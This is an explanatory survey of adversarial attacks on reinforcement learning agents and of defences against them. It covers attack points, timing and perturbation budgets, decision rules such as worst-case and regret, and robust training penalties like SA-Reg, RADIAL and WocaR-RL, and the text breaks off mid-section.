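# Defending reinforcement learning agents when the time and method of attack are unknown

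## How a reinforcement learning agent works and where it can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical reward for the result, and gradually shifting toward actions that earn higher rewards. Engineers have applied it to video games, the board game Go, robots and self-driving cars. Most modern agents store what they learn in a neural network, and a small, well-chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a large change in its output. An attacker can exploit this weakness in a trained agent, or can interfere earlier, while the agent is still learning. Many defences are designed for one kind of attack at one stage, but the owner of a real system seldom knows in advance which kind will come or when.

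### The learning loop

The usual mathematical model of the task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At time step t the environment is in state s_t, the agent takes action a_t and receives reward r_t, and the environment moves to s_{t+1}. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode.

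An agent often has no direct access to the state and works from an observation of it. When an agent drives a car, the state includes the true position of every car on the road, and the observation is the data from its cameras and laser scanners. For simple simulated robots the two are nearly the same, and many papers use the words interchangeably. The distinction matters for security because an attacker can falsify the observation without changing the state.

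The agent's goal is to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + γ³·r_{t+3} + …

With γ near 0 only the next reward counts. With γ near 1, rewards far in the future count almost in full.

Suppose a robot is at a junction in a corridor, with γ = 0.9. If it turns left, it loses 1 point on each of two moves and then earns 10 points for reaching its charging dock, for a return of −1 + 0.9·(−1) + 0.81·10 = 6.2. If it turns right, it hits a wall, loses 2 points and the episode ends, for a return of −2. These returns are the action-values of left and right. An action-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value of the junction, V(s), is the average of its action-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. For a beginner robot that turns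 left half the time, V = 0.5·6.2 + 0.5·(−2) = 2.1. The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is +4.1 for left and −4.1 for right. An action with a positive advantage is better than the policy's current average, and a learning algorithm can use that as a signal to take the action more often.

Most of the experiments on attack and defence use a deep Q-network (DQN) or proximal policy optimization (PPO). A DQN is a neural network that estimates the action-value of every available action, so that the agent can take the one with the highest estimate. PPO trains a network that outputs action probabilities, and raises the probability of actions with positive advantage in deliberately small steps.

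*The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) describes how DQN and PPO also handle experience differently. DQN stores past transitions in a replay buffer, draws random batches from it, and moves each estimate Q(s, a) toward r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. PPO collects a fresh batch with its current policy, makes several updates from it, and typically discards it. A falsified transition in DQN's buffer can therefore be used for training many times. Its error also spreads, because the estimate for one state feeds into the targets for the states that lead to it. In PPO, the false sample is gone after one round, but its effect on the network's weights remains. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset with no live interaction, so the agent can be trusted only as far as that dataset can.

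### Training and deployment

A conventional agent's network weights change during training and stay fixed in deployment, which researchers also call test time. An attacker poisons the agent by changing the rewards, transitions or data from which it learns, and the damage remains after the attacker has gone. An attack on a deployed agent misleads the trained policy without changing its weights. Either kind of attack may be continuous or intermittent.

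Experiments usually keep training and deployment separate. For example, in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark that puts 17 robust learning methods behind one interface, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) train each agent, freeze it, and only then disturb it. In many real systems, the two phases overlap. If an agent keeps learning in use, its deployment experience is also its training data. A false sensor reading meant to cause one wrong turn then enters that data along with its consequences, and the agent learns from a false record. Behzadan and Munir give an older example from spam filtering, in which an attacker labels junk mail as legitimate, knowing that the filter will retrain on the new labels. A policy that looks frozen may also change later. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, note that manufacturers may periodically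 update the policies in cars already on the road. If those updates use data from the same cars, an attack during deployment can also poison the training data for the next release.

### The points of attack

Demontis and colleagues review 86 studies of reinforcement learning security and sort the attacks by what the attacker tampers with. Each part of the loop can be attacked, and the robot at the junction illustrates how.

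In deployment, the most studied point of attack is the observation. If an attacker mirrors the robot's camera image, a policy that reliably finds the dock can turn right into the wall, even though nothing is wrong with the corridor, dock or motors. Formally, the attacker applies a function h to the state, and the agent draws its action from π(· | h(s)) instead of π(· | s). Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that such a change affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. A defender can therefore aim for a policy that chooses the same action despite the change, since such a policy loses nothing.

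An attacker can change an action after the policy has chosen it, so that the network outputs "left" but the motors receive "right". Reading the input correctly doesn't protect the agent from this, and the best it can do is prefer routes on which a wrong move does little harm. Changes to the transitions also take effect regardless of what the agent decides. If someone wets the floor, adds a load or pushes the robot, the same action in the same state leads somewhere else.

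These categories overlap in practice. Demontis and colleagues describe printed stickers that stopped a robot from grasping objects. The attacker changes the physical scene, but the stickers affect the robot through its camera, and the attacker needs no access to its electronics.

Rewards matter only while the agent is learning, because a frozen policy doesn't use them. If an attacker gives the robot 10 points for hitting the wall, it will learn to hit the wall. Tampering can also be much sparser. One attack in the survey by Demontis and colleagues flips the sign of the reward only occasionally, when the environment reaches a state that the attacker has picked. An attacker with access to stored data, meaning the replay buffer or an offline dataset, can rewrite observations, actions and rewards after they are recorded. Besides making the agent generally worse, an attacker can use tampering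 during training to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal appears.

Finally, an attacker can act through other agents in the environment without corrupting any signal. Demontis and colleagues report a two-player game in which an opponent learned behaviour that left its victim unable to win, even though every observation the victim received was accurate. A rival robot that parks in the left-hand corridor obstructs the robot at the junction in the same way. Limiting the size of sensor errors, however strictly, would not rule out this kind of attack.

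Published lists of attack points differ slightly. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the policy itself as a target, along with the environment, observations, rewards and actions. Chen and colleagues also test delays in sensing and acting, which matter a great deal for a robot that has to keep its balance.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the network's weights, and can calculate which change to the input will do the most harm. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might observe states and rewards without knowing the learning algorithm. Demontis and colleagues say that full knowledge is unrealistic in practice but useful for testing, because it puts an upper bound on the damage. Attackers who lack the weights commonly train a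 substitute agent on the same task, develop an attack on the substitute, and use that attack on the real target.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried both situations in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, one of the first demonstrations that trained policies fail under tiny changes to their input. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) using the algorithms DQN, TRPO and A3C. The input was the last four screen images in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation or action at one step. In the main version, each pixel could change by at most ε.

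The fast gradient sign method computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the network away from its preferred action, then changes the pixel by ε in that direction. For a linear function with weights w_i, this shifts the output by ε times the sum of the |w_i|. The input here has 28,224 numbers, so even at ε = 0.001 the shift is about 28 times the average absolute weight. Deep networks are close enough to linear over short distances that the same arithmetic works on them.

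In many cases, changes of size ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so converting the image back to 8 bits removes the change. An attacker would have to alter the agent's input after it has been converted from 8-bit format, so this setting is more a measure of fragility than a practical threat. DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, though the comparison rests on at most three policies per game and algorithm. Attacks computed on a substitute agent did less damage, and even less when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered scores considerably in most games. Even the black-box attackers in these tests had access to the training environment, which an outsider may not have.

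### Standard tasks, returns and budgets

Atari games remain one of the two common test beds. The other is a set of simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, which a policy must move forward by applying torques at the joints. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Ant's usual budget is the same as HalfCheetah's, but readers have to check each paper for Humanoid's.

| Task | Body | Numbers observed | Joint torques | Points per step for staying upright | Usual observation budget ε |
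|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, moves in a plane | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | Two legs, moves in a plane | 17 | 6 | 1 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | Front and back leg, moves in a plane | 17 | 6 | None | 0.15 |
| Ant | Four legs | 105 | 8 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Humanoid | Two legs, two arms | 348 | 17 | 5 | – |

Papers on these tasks report the nominal return, which is the total reward an agent collects when nobody attacks it, and the attacked return, which is the total under a specified attack. Both are normally undiscounted sums over the episode.

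Returns in the thousands are easy to misread without the reward formula. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents the current version of the task, the agent earns 1 point per step for staying upright plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The episode ends if it falls. An agent that stands still for all 1,000 steps therefore scores about 1,000, and one that scores 3,500 over the same number of steps is travelling at roughly 2.5 metres per second. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Hopper policy with an established defence and measured a nominal return of 3,555. Under the most damaging of three families of attack, its return fell to about 1,130. If the robot kept its normal pace, that return would mean it fell after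 about 320 steps, or two and a half simulated seconds.

HalfCheetah, by contrast, has no upright bonus and its episodes never end early, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, so the return is about 1,000 times the average speed, minus a penalty for effort. In tests by Andam and colleagues, one HalfCheetah agent's return fell from 5,666 to −89 under attack, meaning it made practically no headway. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists 5 points per upright step, so a figure that stands in place can score 5,000. Because the scales differ this much, Chen and colleagues convert returns to a common scale, with fixed reference returns for each task at 0 and 100, before averaging across tasks.

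The budgets need to be interpreted with the same care. Andam and colleagues, following earlier work, let the attacker change every number in the observation by up to ε at every step. In Hopper those numbers mix metres, radians and speeds, so a single ε makes sense only after rescaling, and Chen and colleagues apply it to normalized observations. If each reading typically varies by about one unit after rescaling, 0.075 is a modest sensor error, but the attacker chooses the errors for all 11 readings together and can choose new ones at each step. The number of readings can also change between versions of a task. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page lists 105 for the current version, including 78 contact forces that the previous version left out by default, so an attacker with the same ε = 0.15 can alter nearly four times as many numbers.

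## Whether, when and how an attack comes

A perturbation budget limits only the size of each change an attacker makes. To test a defence, researchers write down a full threat model, which covers what the attacker can change, in which phase, how often and by how much, as well as what the attacker knows and is trying to achieve. The owner of a deployed robot can't do this because they don't know whether, when or how anyone will attack.

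### Whether an attack comes at all

Many agents may never be attacked. If a defence lowers such an agent's nominal return, the owner loses performance in every episode without any benefit. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) give two reasons to expect attacks that are rarer and weaker than most defences assume. An attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly they can attack. Finding the most harmful perturbations is also a difficult learning problem.

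Defences vary widely in how much they reduce nominal performance, meaning performance without an attack. Many add a robustness term to the training objective, and Andam and colleagues count the weight on that term among the most important settings, because it controls the balance between nominal return and robustness. But robustness doesn't always reduce nominal performance. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), four agents find routes across an 8-by-8 grid. Undefended PPO policies had a success rate of 95.8% without an attack and 2.5% under the worst of 21 attack settings. Training on attacked observations raised the worst-case rate to 59.2%, and a recipe that added smoothing during training raised it to 77.5%. Without an attack, the success rate was 96.7% for the first defence and 95.0% for the second. With only 30 episodes per attack setting, neither is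 clearly different from the undefended 95.8%.

Two other defences in the same comparison, both applied after training, reduced the success rate without attacks to below 60%. One of them had the largest proven safety margin of all the methods, so an owner who chose by that margin alone would have ended up with this low success rate. Defences can also lengthen training. The defence by Liu and colleagues had a higher return without attacks than its three rivals on all four robots tested, but took about twice as long to train.

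### When it comes

Early experiments, including those of Huang and colleagues, perturbed every observation. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that an attacker can choose which steps of an L-step episode to attack in 2^L ways, and that most steps aren't worth attacking. In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, but can lose the point as the ball arrives.

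Their strategically timed attack finds these moments from the policy's own preferences. It computes

c(s) = max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s),

the probability of the most preferred action minus that of the least preferred, and acts only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. If the robot at the junction has learned to turn left with probability 0.98 and right with probability 0.02, then c = 0.96 and the attack goes ahead. Where every direction is equally good, c is near 0 and the attacker waits. For a DQN, Lin and colleagues first convert the action-values with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^Q. When the attack does act, it searches for a small image change that makes the agent take its least preferred action.

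Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps reduced the agents' scores as much as attacking every step. The agents were undefended, and the attacker had access to their internals. The measure c is only a rough guide to how much a moment matters, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. With two actions worth 10 and 9, c is 0.46. If all rewards were ten times larger, the actions would be worth 100 and 90 and c would be almost 1, although the game would be the same. An attacker therefore has to tune β to each agent.

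Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to sensor noise in simulated robots and vehicles. Their attacker blanked out the sensor readings, blurred them, or added noise computed from the network's gradients. In a task where a vehicle collects bananas, a DQN agent scored 12.1 without an attack and 10.8 with noise at random moments. Its score fell to 6.9 when the noise was timed by the rule from Lin and colleagues, and to 3.2 with a refined rule that keeps updating its weights on the actions. The random attacker was limited to 40 attacks per episode, but the paper doesn't report how often the others attacked, so the lower scores under timed attacks may be partly due to more frequent attacks.

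An attack's success rate, meaning the share of attempts that change the agent's action, is a poor guide to the damage it does. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) reports a strategically timed attack on policies for simulated highway driving that all scored about 22 when unattacked. Against a policy trained with RADIAL, a defence that makes actions less sensitive to input changes, only 5% of attempts changed the action, yet the score fell to 4.16. Against one of the paper's own policies, 60% of attempts changed the action and the score was still 20.1. This second policy loses less when it takes a wrong action, for example by leaving more room around other cars.

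Research on sparse attacks continues. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) caps the number of attacked steps against a driving policy and uses expert knowledge to speed up the attacker's training. Recent work also shows that scattered strikes are not always the best use of a limited number of steps. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, study an attacker who jams the link between a controller and a machine, so that the motors keep repeating their last command. They measure the machine's distance from balance by a quantity V. Each jammed time step can multiply V by at most G², where G > 1 depends on the machine, while each clean interval of length τ multiplies it by at most e^(−λτ), which is less than 1. After N jammed steps, V can be no larger than

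V₀ · G^(2N) · (one factor e^(−λτ) for each clean interval).

For a fixed N, this limit is highest when the attacker jams in one unbroken block, with no clean intervals. For a simulated pendulum, G is 1.22, so one jammed step can increase V by up to 49%, and it takes at least nine to get from a typical start to a crash. In practice, a single block had to last 30 steps to crash 95% of episodes. The formula gives an upper limit on harm, so it doesn't prove that a block is the worst schedule in every run. But an attacker trained to choose its own schedule against a standard pendulum controller also settled on one unbroken block. Against the same controller, jamming at regular intervals caused a crash in only 3% of episodes.

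The position of a block also matters. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that see through a camera and keep a running memory of the scene. The table gives results for the most robust of them, R2-Dreamer, on four simulated control tasks. The scores are averages over several noise sizes, five targeted attacks and random noise, and a score of 1 is perfect.

| Frames attacked | Share of frames | Score |
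|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.581 |
| First half of the episode | 50% | 0.749 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.771 |
| Second half of the episode | 50% | 0.808 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.937 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.955 |

Three of these schedules attack half the frames but do different amounts of damage. Zhang and colleagues say early attacks do more harm because the agent's memory carries errors forward after the attack stops. But an early attack can also leave the robot in a bad physical position, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. Attacking every fourth frame did little harm here, whereas Lin and colleagues found that attacking a quarter of the steps, if well chosen, did as much harm as attacking all of them. The agents and tasks differ, but the contrast fits the banana experiment, in which randomly timed attacks were also weak.

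### A model of random switching

An intermittent attack is active in some periods and absent in others. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) models it as a Markov chain with two states, normal and attacked, in which the next state depends only on the current one. After a normal step, the next step is normal with probability m, and an attack starts with probability 1 − m. After an attacked step, the attack stops with probability n.

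Let p be the long-run share of attacked steps. Over a long run, the attack must start as often as it stops, so

(1 − p)(1 − m) = p·n, which gives p = (1 − m) / (1 − m + n).

With m = 0.995 and n = 0.005, p = 0.005/0.010 = 0.5. With m = n = 0.5, p = 0.5/1 = 0.5. Half of all steps are under attack in both cases, but the average attack lasts 1/n steps, which is 200 in the first case and 2 in the second. A 1,000-step episode would contain about 5 switches in the first case and 500 in the second. A defence that takes 50 steps to recognize an attack could help for most of a 200-step block but would be useless against two-step bursts. The schedule also affects learning. In attack-free tests, a PPO agent that Havens and colleagues had trained under long blocks reached 47% of its normal return, compared with 79% after training under rapid alternation.

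Havens and colleagues assume that normal steps outnumber attacked ones and write this as n < m, but that condition doesn't guarantee it. If m = 0.9 and n = 0.05, the condition holds but attacks fill two thirds of all steps. The correct condition is n > 1 − m.

Experiments often use simpler schedules. Havens and colleagues also ran attacks in fixed blocks of 5,000 steps on and 10,000 off, so the agent was under attack one third of the time. Liu and colleagues tested one attacker that switched periodically and another that, at regular intervals, switched on or off with a set probability. If the probability of switching on equals that of switching off, the agent is under attack half the time in the long run, and changing the probability alters only the length of the blocks. None of these schedules depends on what the agent is doing, so a defence that passes such a test could still fail against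 an attacker who waits for critical moments.

### What form it takes

The form of an attack includes the point of attack, its strength and the method for choosing each perturbation. In most tests the attacker can also reverse a perturbation completely from one step to the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, compare this to a wind that blows hard from one direction and, a moment later, equally hard from the opposite one. Real disturbances usually change more gradually. Liang and colleagues call perturbations temporally coupled if the change between steps is bounded as well as the size. If δ_t is the perturbation at step t, then

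‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ_{t+1} − δ_t‖ ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to ε/5. In Hopper, where ε is 0.075, a sensor error can then change by at most 0.015 per step, so it takes at least ten steps to swing from −0.075 to +0.075. Two perturbations of size at most ε cannot differ by more than 2ε, so an ε̄ of 2ε or more has no effect.

Coupling reduces the attacker's options, so the best coupled attack can't do more harm than the best uncoupled one. In these tests, however, the attacks are learned by a model trained against the particular agent, and training may find a good strategy more easily among fewer options. A steady push in one direction can also be harder to balance against than pushes that alternate. Liang and colleagues found that robots trained with an established worst-case defence tended to fall to one side under coupled attacks, and they built a defence called GRAD that trains agents against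 both coupled and uncoupled attacks. The newer attack *CIVA* (2026) also keeps its perturbations coherent across frames, because an agent with memory smooths out isolated noise, and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses past information to correlate its perturbations over time.

No single attack is the strongest against every agent. Zhang and colleagues compared five targeted attacks on 80 combinations of agent and task. Making the agent underestimate its prospects did the most damage in 32 of them, making its actions more random in 28, and pushing its actions away from its normal choices in 12. The other two attacks, on its internal memory and predictions, did the most damage in 4 each.

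An attack's strength also depends on its settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of a learned attack, PA-AD, that differed only in their settings. Versions that worked well against one defence often failed against others. A defence that withstands an attack with settings chosen for another defence may therefore have faced a weak version of it.

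Even "random noise" is an imprecise description of an attack. Belaire et al. and Liu et al. both report results for a HalfCheetah policy from the defence PA-ATLA-PPO, with a nominal return of 6,289, under random perturbations with ε = 0.15. The attacked return is 3,414 in Belaire et al. and 6,215 in Liu et al., probably because the two groups generated the noise differently.

Attackers can also have goals other than lowering the return. Lin and colleagues used a second attack to steer agents toward a chosen state up to 40 steps ahead, and it succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of five games.

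### What to aim for

A policy that does well under attack may do worse without one, so a defender needs a rule for choosing between policies. Three common rules are to maximize expected return given a probability of attack, to maximize the worst-case return, and to minimize the maximum regret. Regret is the return lost compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose policy A earns 100 without an attack and 30 under attack, while policy B earns 70 and 50. Without an attack, A is better, so B's regret is 100 − 70 = 30. Under attack, B is better, so A's regret is 50 − 30 = 20.

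| Policy | Unattacked return | Attacked return | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

B is the better choice under the worst-case aim because its lowest return is 50, compared with 30 for A. A is the better choice under minimax regret because its largest regret is 20, compared with 30 for B. If an episode is attacked with probability q, the expected return is 100 − 70q for A and 70 − 20q for B. These are equal at q = 0.6, so A has the higher expected return below that and B above it.

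A defence that lowers return by x when there is no attack and raises it by y when there is one increases expected return if the probability of an attack, q, is greater than x/(x + y). In the path-finding study, the strongest defence lowered the success rate by 0.8 percentage points without an attack and raised it by 75 points under the worst attack, so it improves the expected success rate if such attacks occur in more than about 1% of episodes.

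Expected return is the natural aim if the owner can estimate q, as with sensor faults that occur at a known rate. But a deliberate attacker may respond to the defence. If an attack takes few resources and the attacker learns that the owner has deployed A, q may rise toward 1, and B becomes the better choice. This is the main argument for the worst-case aim. The argument against it is that it ignores how well a policy does the rest of the time. For less critical uses, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* suggests a compromise, averaging the return over a chosen fraction of the most damaging attackers instead of considering only the worst one.

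Regret is another compromise. In control theory, *Regret-Optimal Defense Against Stealthy Adversaries* (2024) presents it as a balance between worst-case designs, which may be too cautious, and average-case designs, which can be too optimistic under attack. Regret there compares the controller with an ideal one that knows all past and future attacks. A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would pick can change the choice. Suppose a policy C is added that earns 40 unattacked and 75 attacked. The largest regrets become 45 for A, 30 for B and 60 for C, so the choice switches from A to B although neither policy has changed.

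"Regret" also has two meanings in this literature. Liu and colleagues measure it against the best policy in hindsight, as in the table. Belaire and colleagues define it as how much value a policy loses under attack. By that definition, regret is 70 for A and 20 for B, so minimizing it picks B.

A defender who has both policies can pick one at random for each episode. Running A in 60% of episodes and B in the rest averages 88 without an attack and 38 under one, each 12 less than the better policy for that case would average. This lowers the largest expected regret from 20 to 12, provided the attacker can't see which policy is running before deciding whether to attack.

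## Making a policy insensitive to small changes in its input

A defender who doesn't know when an attack will come can train one policy that acts almost the same whether or not someone is tampering with its observations. The policy runs unchanged in every episode, so the defender doesn't have to detect or respond to the attack. Most such methods add a term to the training objective that penalizes the policy for reacting to small input changes. Some also give a certificate, a proven lower bound on performance that holds for every attack within a stated budget.

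### The state-adversarial decision process

The usual mathematical form of this problem comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which adds an attacker to the Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent a state h(s) chosen from a set B(s) of allowed states. In most experiments, B(s) is the ε-ball around s, meaning every state whose readings all lie within ε of the true ones. The environment still uses the true state s to determine the reward and the next state.

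For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of each state satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) · E[r + γ·V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state after action a in the true state s. Starting from any guess for V and applying this equation repeatedly converges to the right answer. In a small task, a defender can therefore compute exactly how much the strongest attacker could take.

The true state is always in its own ε-ball, so the attacker may also leave any observation unchanged. The worst-case attacker can therefore start late, attack in bursts or strike only at critical moments. None of these attacks can push the return below the worst case, so the defender doesn't need to know when attacks will come. Zhang and colleagues do assume that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state, but this doesn't weaken the attacker when returns are discounted and the policy is frozen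 and has no memory. The attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which a rule based on the current state does as well as one that also tracks time or history.

Finding the best policy is harder under attack than in an ordinary task. An example from Zhang and colleagues has three states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and an attacker who can make any state look like any other. The agent earns 1 point per step for action 2 in state 1 and for action 1 in states 2 and 3, and nothing otherwise. Without an attack, the best policy earns a point at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An attacker who shows state 1 as state 2, and the other two as state 1, makes this policy choose the wrong action every time, which reduces its return to 0. A policy that ignores its input and chooses between the actions with equal probability earns 50 on average, with or without the attacker.

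A policy that always takes action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3, but if it starts in state 1, it stays there forever and earns 0. No other policy guarantees 100 from state 2, so no single policy is best from every starting state. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state. The training methods below are designed to find a good compromise.

### The price of a single policy

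A fixed policy has to be cautious all the time. In the three-state example, the coin toss has the higher expected return only if more than half of the episodes come under attack.

The defender also has to choose ε in advance. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested three HalfCheetah policies against an attack that searches for the observation that changes the action most. Two of them, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, are versions of PPO with the penalties described below, both trained for ε = 0.15.

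| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.0375 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, undefended | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

At half the planned strength (ε = 0.075), the undefended policy still had the highest return, so an owner who expected attacks of this kind to be no stronger than that would have done better without either defence. At full strength, both defences raised the return by about 2,500 points. The owner of a policy trained this way doesn't need to know when an attack will come, but still needs a good idea of how strong it will be.

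The loss in nominal return varies between tasks. In the platform game CoinRun, RADIAL lowered PPO's nominal return from 8.31 to 7.12 on the training levels but made almost no difference on new levels (6.65 without it and 6.66 with it). When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 5/255 of the brightness range, the undefended policy's return on new levels fell to 3.36, while the defended policy's was 6.67.

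### Bounding what a network can output

The penalties depend on how far a network's output can move when its input moves by up to ε. Nobody can try every input in the ε-ball, but bounds on the output's movement take little compute.

Interval bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a sensor reads 1 and the true input x can differ from the reading by up to ε = 0.1, so x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. One unit in the network computes 2x, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and another computes x + 1, which lies between 1.9 and 2.1. If the output is the first unit minus the second, the method pairs the lowest value of each unit with the highest value of the other and gets a range from 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3 to 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3. But the output is 2x − (x + 1) = x − 1, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. The computed range contains every possible output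 but is three times too wide, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same x. In a deep network, this extra width can build up from layer to layer.

Convex relaxation keeps more of that information. It expresses each unit's upper and lower limits as linear functions of the input, so the two x terms in the example partly cancel and the range is exact. Real networks also contain bends, most often a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a unit's value z before that step can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the result lies between 0 and the straight line (z + 1)/2, and the method uses these two lines as limits in place of the bend. This takes a constant factor more computation than running the network normally. Oikarinen and colleagues use interval bounds for speed, while Zhang and colleagues use convex relaxation.

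### Three training penalties

**SA-Reg** is the penalty that Zhang and colleagues derived from their decision process. It measures how much a perturbation can change the agent's action probabilities, using the total-variation distance

D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)) = ½ · Σ_a |π(a | s) − π(a | ŝ)|.

If the robot at the junction turns left with probability 0.98, and a false reading lowers this to 0.90, the distance is ½·(0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. Training then minimizes

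usual loss + λ · (average over visited states of the largest D within the ε-ball).

The weight λ sets how much nominal return the defender will give up for steadier actions. For simulated robots, the policy outputs an average torque for each joint and adds random variation during training, and the penalty is half the squared shift in that average, measured in standard deviations. For a DQN, the penalty falls until the preferred action's value exceeds every other action's by a small margin everywhere in the ε-ball.

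To find the largest change within the ball, Zhang and colleagues either minimize an upper bound from convex relaxation or search with gradients plus random noise. The search needs noise because the distance is at its minimum, zero, at the true state, so a plain gradient search starting there would never move. With the noisy search, the lowest return under five attacks rose from 733 to 1,403 in Hopper, from 914 to 2,468 in Walker2d and from 884 to 6,074 in Humanoid. Nominal return rose too, and in Humanoid it went from 5,271 to 6,624. PPO trained on attacked observations without the penalty barely learned to walk. Its nominal return in Hopper was 174 when the attacks covered half of training. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), returned to training under attack with a stronger, learned attacker.

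**RADIAL**, by Oikarinen and colleagues, penalizes changes according to how much they would cost. Its loss is κ times the usual loss plus (1 − κ) times an adversarial loss. For a DQN that prefers action a, every worse action y contributes

d · max(0, highest possible Q(s, y) − lowest possible Q(s, a) + d/2), where d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, y).

At the junction, left is worth 6.2 and right is worth −2, so d = 8.2. Suppose that within the ε-ball the estimate for left could fall to 3 and the estimate for right could rise to 4. The ranges overlap, so a false reading might send the robot into the wall, and the penalty is 8.2·(4 − 3 + 4.1) ≈ 42. If training narrows the ranges until left is at least 5 and right is at most 0.5, the term in brackets is negative and the penalty disappears. If right were worth 6.1, d would be 0.1 and even a wide overlap would add little penalty, because choosing the wrong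 action would hardly matter.

For PPO, RADIAL computes the training loss with a pessimistic version of the policy. Every action with a positive advantage gets the lowest probability it could have within the ε-ball, and every action with a negative advantage gets the highest. Lowering this loss also limits the loss under any perturbation within the ε-ball.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game RoadRunner to withstand input changes of up to ε = 1/255. They then attacked the agents at up to five times that strength, using a method that tries to make the agent choose any different action.

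| Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DQN with SA-Reg | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| DQN with RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

This type of attack is fairly weak, and in the game Freeway it even raised some scores slightly.

SA-Reg and RADIAL both treat each step separately. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent that can walk home either right beside a bomb or well away from it. A network can be very steady on both routes, but even a tiny deviation on the first is fatal. The paper's method, **WocaR-RL** (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains the agent to prefer the safer route.

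It starts by computing, for each state, the set of actions an attacker could induce within the ε-ball, using convex relaxation. It then trains a second network to estimate a worst-case action-value. The target for that estimate is

r + γ · (lowest worst-case value among the actions an attacker could induce in s′),

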